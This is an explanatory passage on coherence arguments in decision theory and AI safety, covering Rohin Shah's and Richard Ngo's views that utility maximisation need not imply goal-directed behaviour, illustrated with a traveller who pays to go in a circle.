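These arguments assume that the agent cares only about what they end up with. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, argues that we can't take this for granted, in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents would appear coherent. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so an agent can maximise a utility function without having goals.

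The first premise is easy to prove if outcomes are whole histories. We can give a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent acts exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. The agent's behaviour then has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible. This works for an agent that twitches at random or pays to trade in circles. If we give every history the same utility, all behaviour is optimal.

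Richard Ngo's essay *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines the argument using someone who pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, and only the traveller's location and money matter, the trip wastes $150. If outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may have wanted to make the trip. A post from AI Impacts notes that this is common. Someone who flies out for a holiday and back has paid an airline to end up where they began, and people don't think the airline has exploited them.

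Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms still rule out some preferences over histories. If an agent prefers history X to history Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no utility function can represent those preferences. But an agent lives through only one history, and we never see it choose again between exactly the same three. The axioms restrict the agent's full set of preferences, including those about choices it will never face. We can infer only a few of these from its behaviour.

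Ngo points out that if we try to recover the original argument by counting only snapshots as outcomes, we exclude reasonable goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot will show whether they succeeded, since the records may be lost or false. Shah suggested the case of a musician who wants to play a whole song. Playing the last note with a false memory of having played the rest wouldn't satisfy them. People who care about keeping promises, or about not using certain means, also care about more than the final state of the world.

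Even if outcomes are snapshots, the traveller's choices don't have to contradict each other. When the traveller returns to San Francisco, they are older, have new memories and may be sunburnt. Described in enough detail, this is a state they have never been in before, so their choices don't show that they prefer San Jose to San Francisco and San Francisco to San Jose in the same circumstances. Ngo adds that an agent's preferences might have changed during the trip, which the axioms don't forbid.

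In everyday life, we ignore most of these differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we suspect they are being inconsistent, even though the second time they also remember refusing. We assume this memory doesn't matter to them, just as we assume people don't care about the exact pattern of static on a television. Reasonable preferences are usually about broader features of the world, such as whether someone is safe, has enough money or has kept a promise. If we describe outcomes using only those features, an agent who keeps paying to exchange the same three items has probably made a mistake.

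Ngo accepts that such a description would give the claim about coherence some content, but points out that the axioms don't supply the description. We have to choose the features that people consider important, and if we leave out those that extend over time, we exclude goals that people have. He would rather ask directly whether an agent is pursuing a goal, and admit that the answer involves judgment. In a later note, he says he is no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence but still accepts the broad argument.

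Knowing an agent's origins can help us choose the features. If engineers have trained a system to achieve certain results with few resources, a desire to trade in circles for its own sake probably doesn't explain its trades, because the training would have discouraged that desire. We could also ask whether the traveller would accept a free ticket that kept them in San Francisco, since someone who wanted the trip would turn it down.
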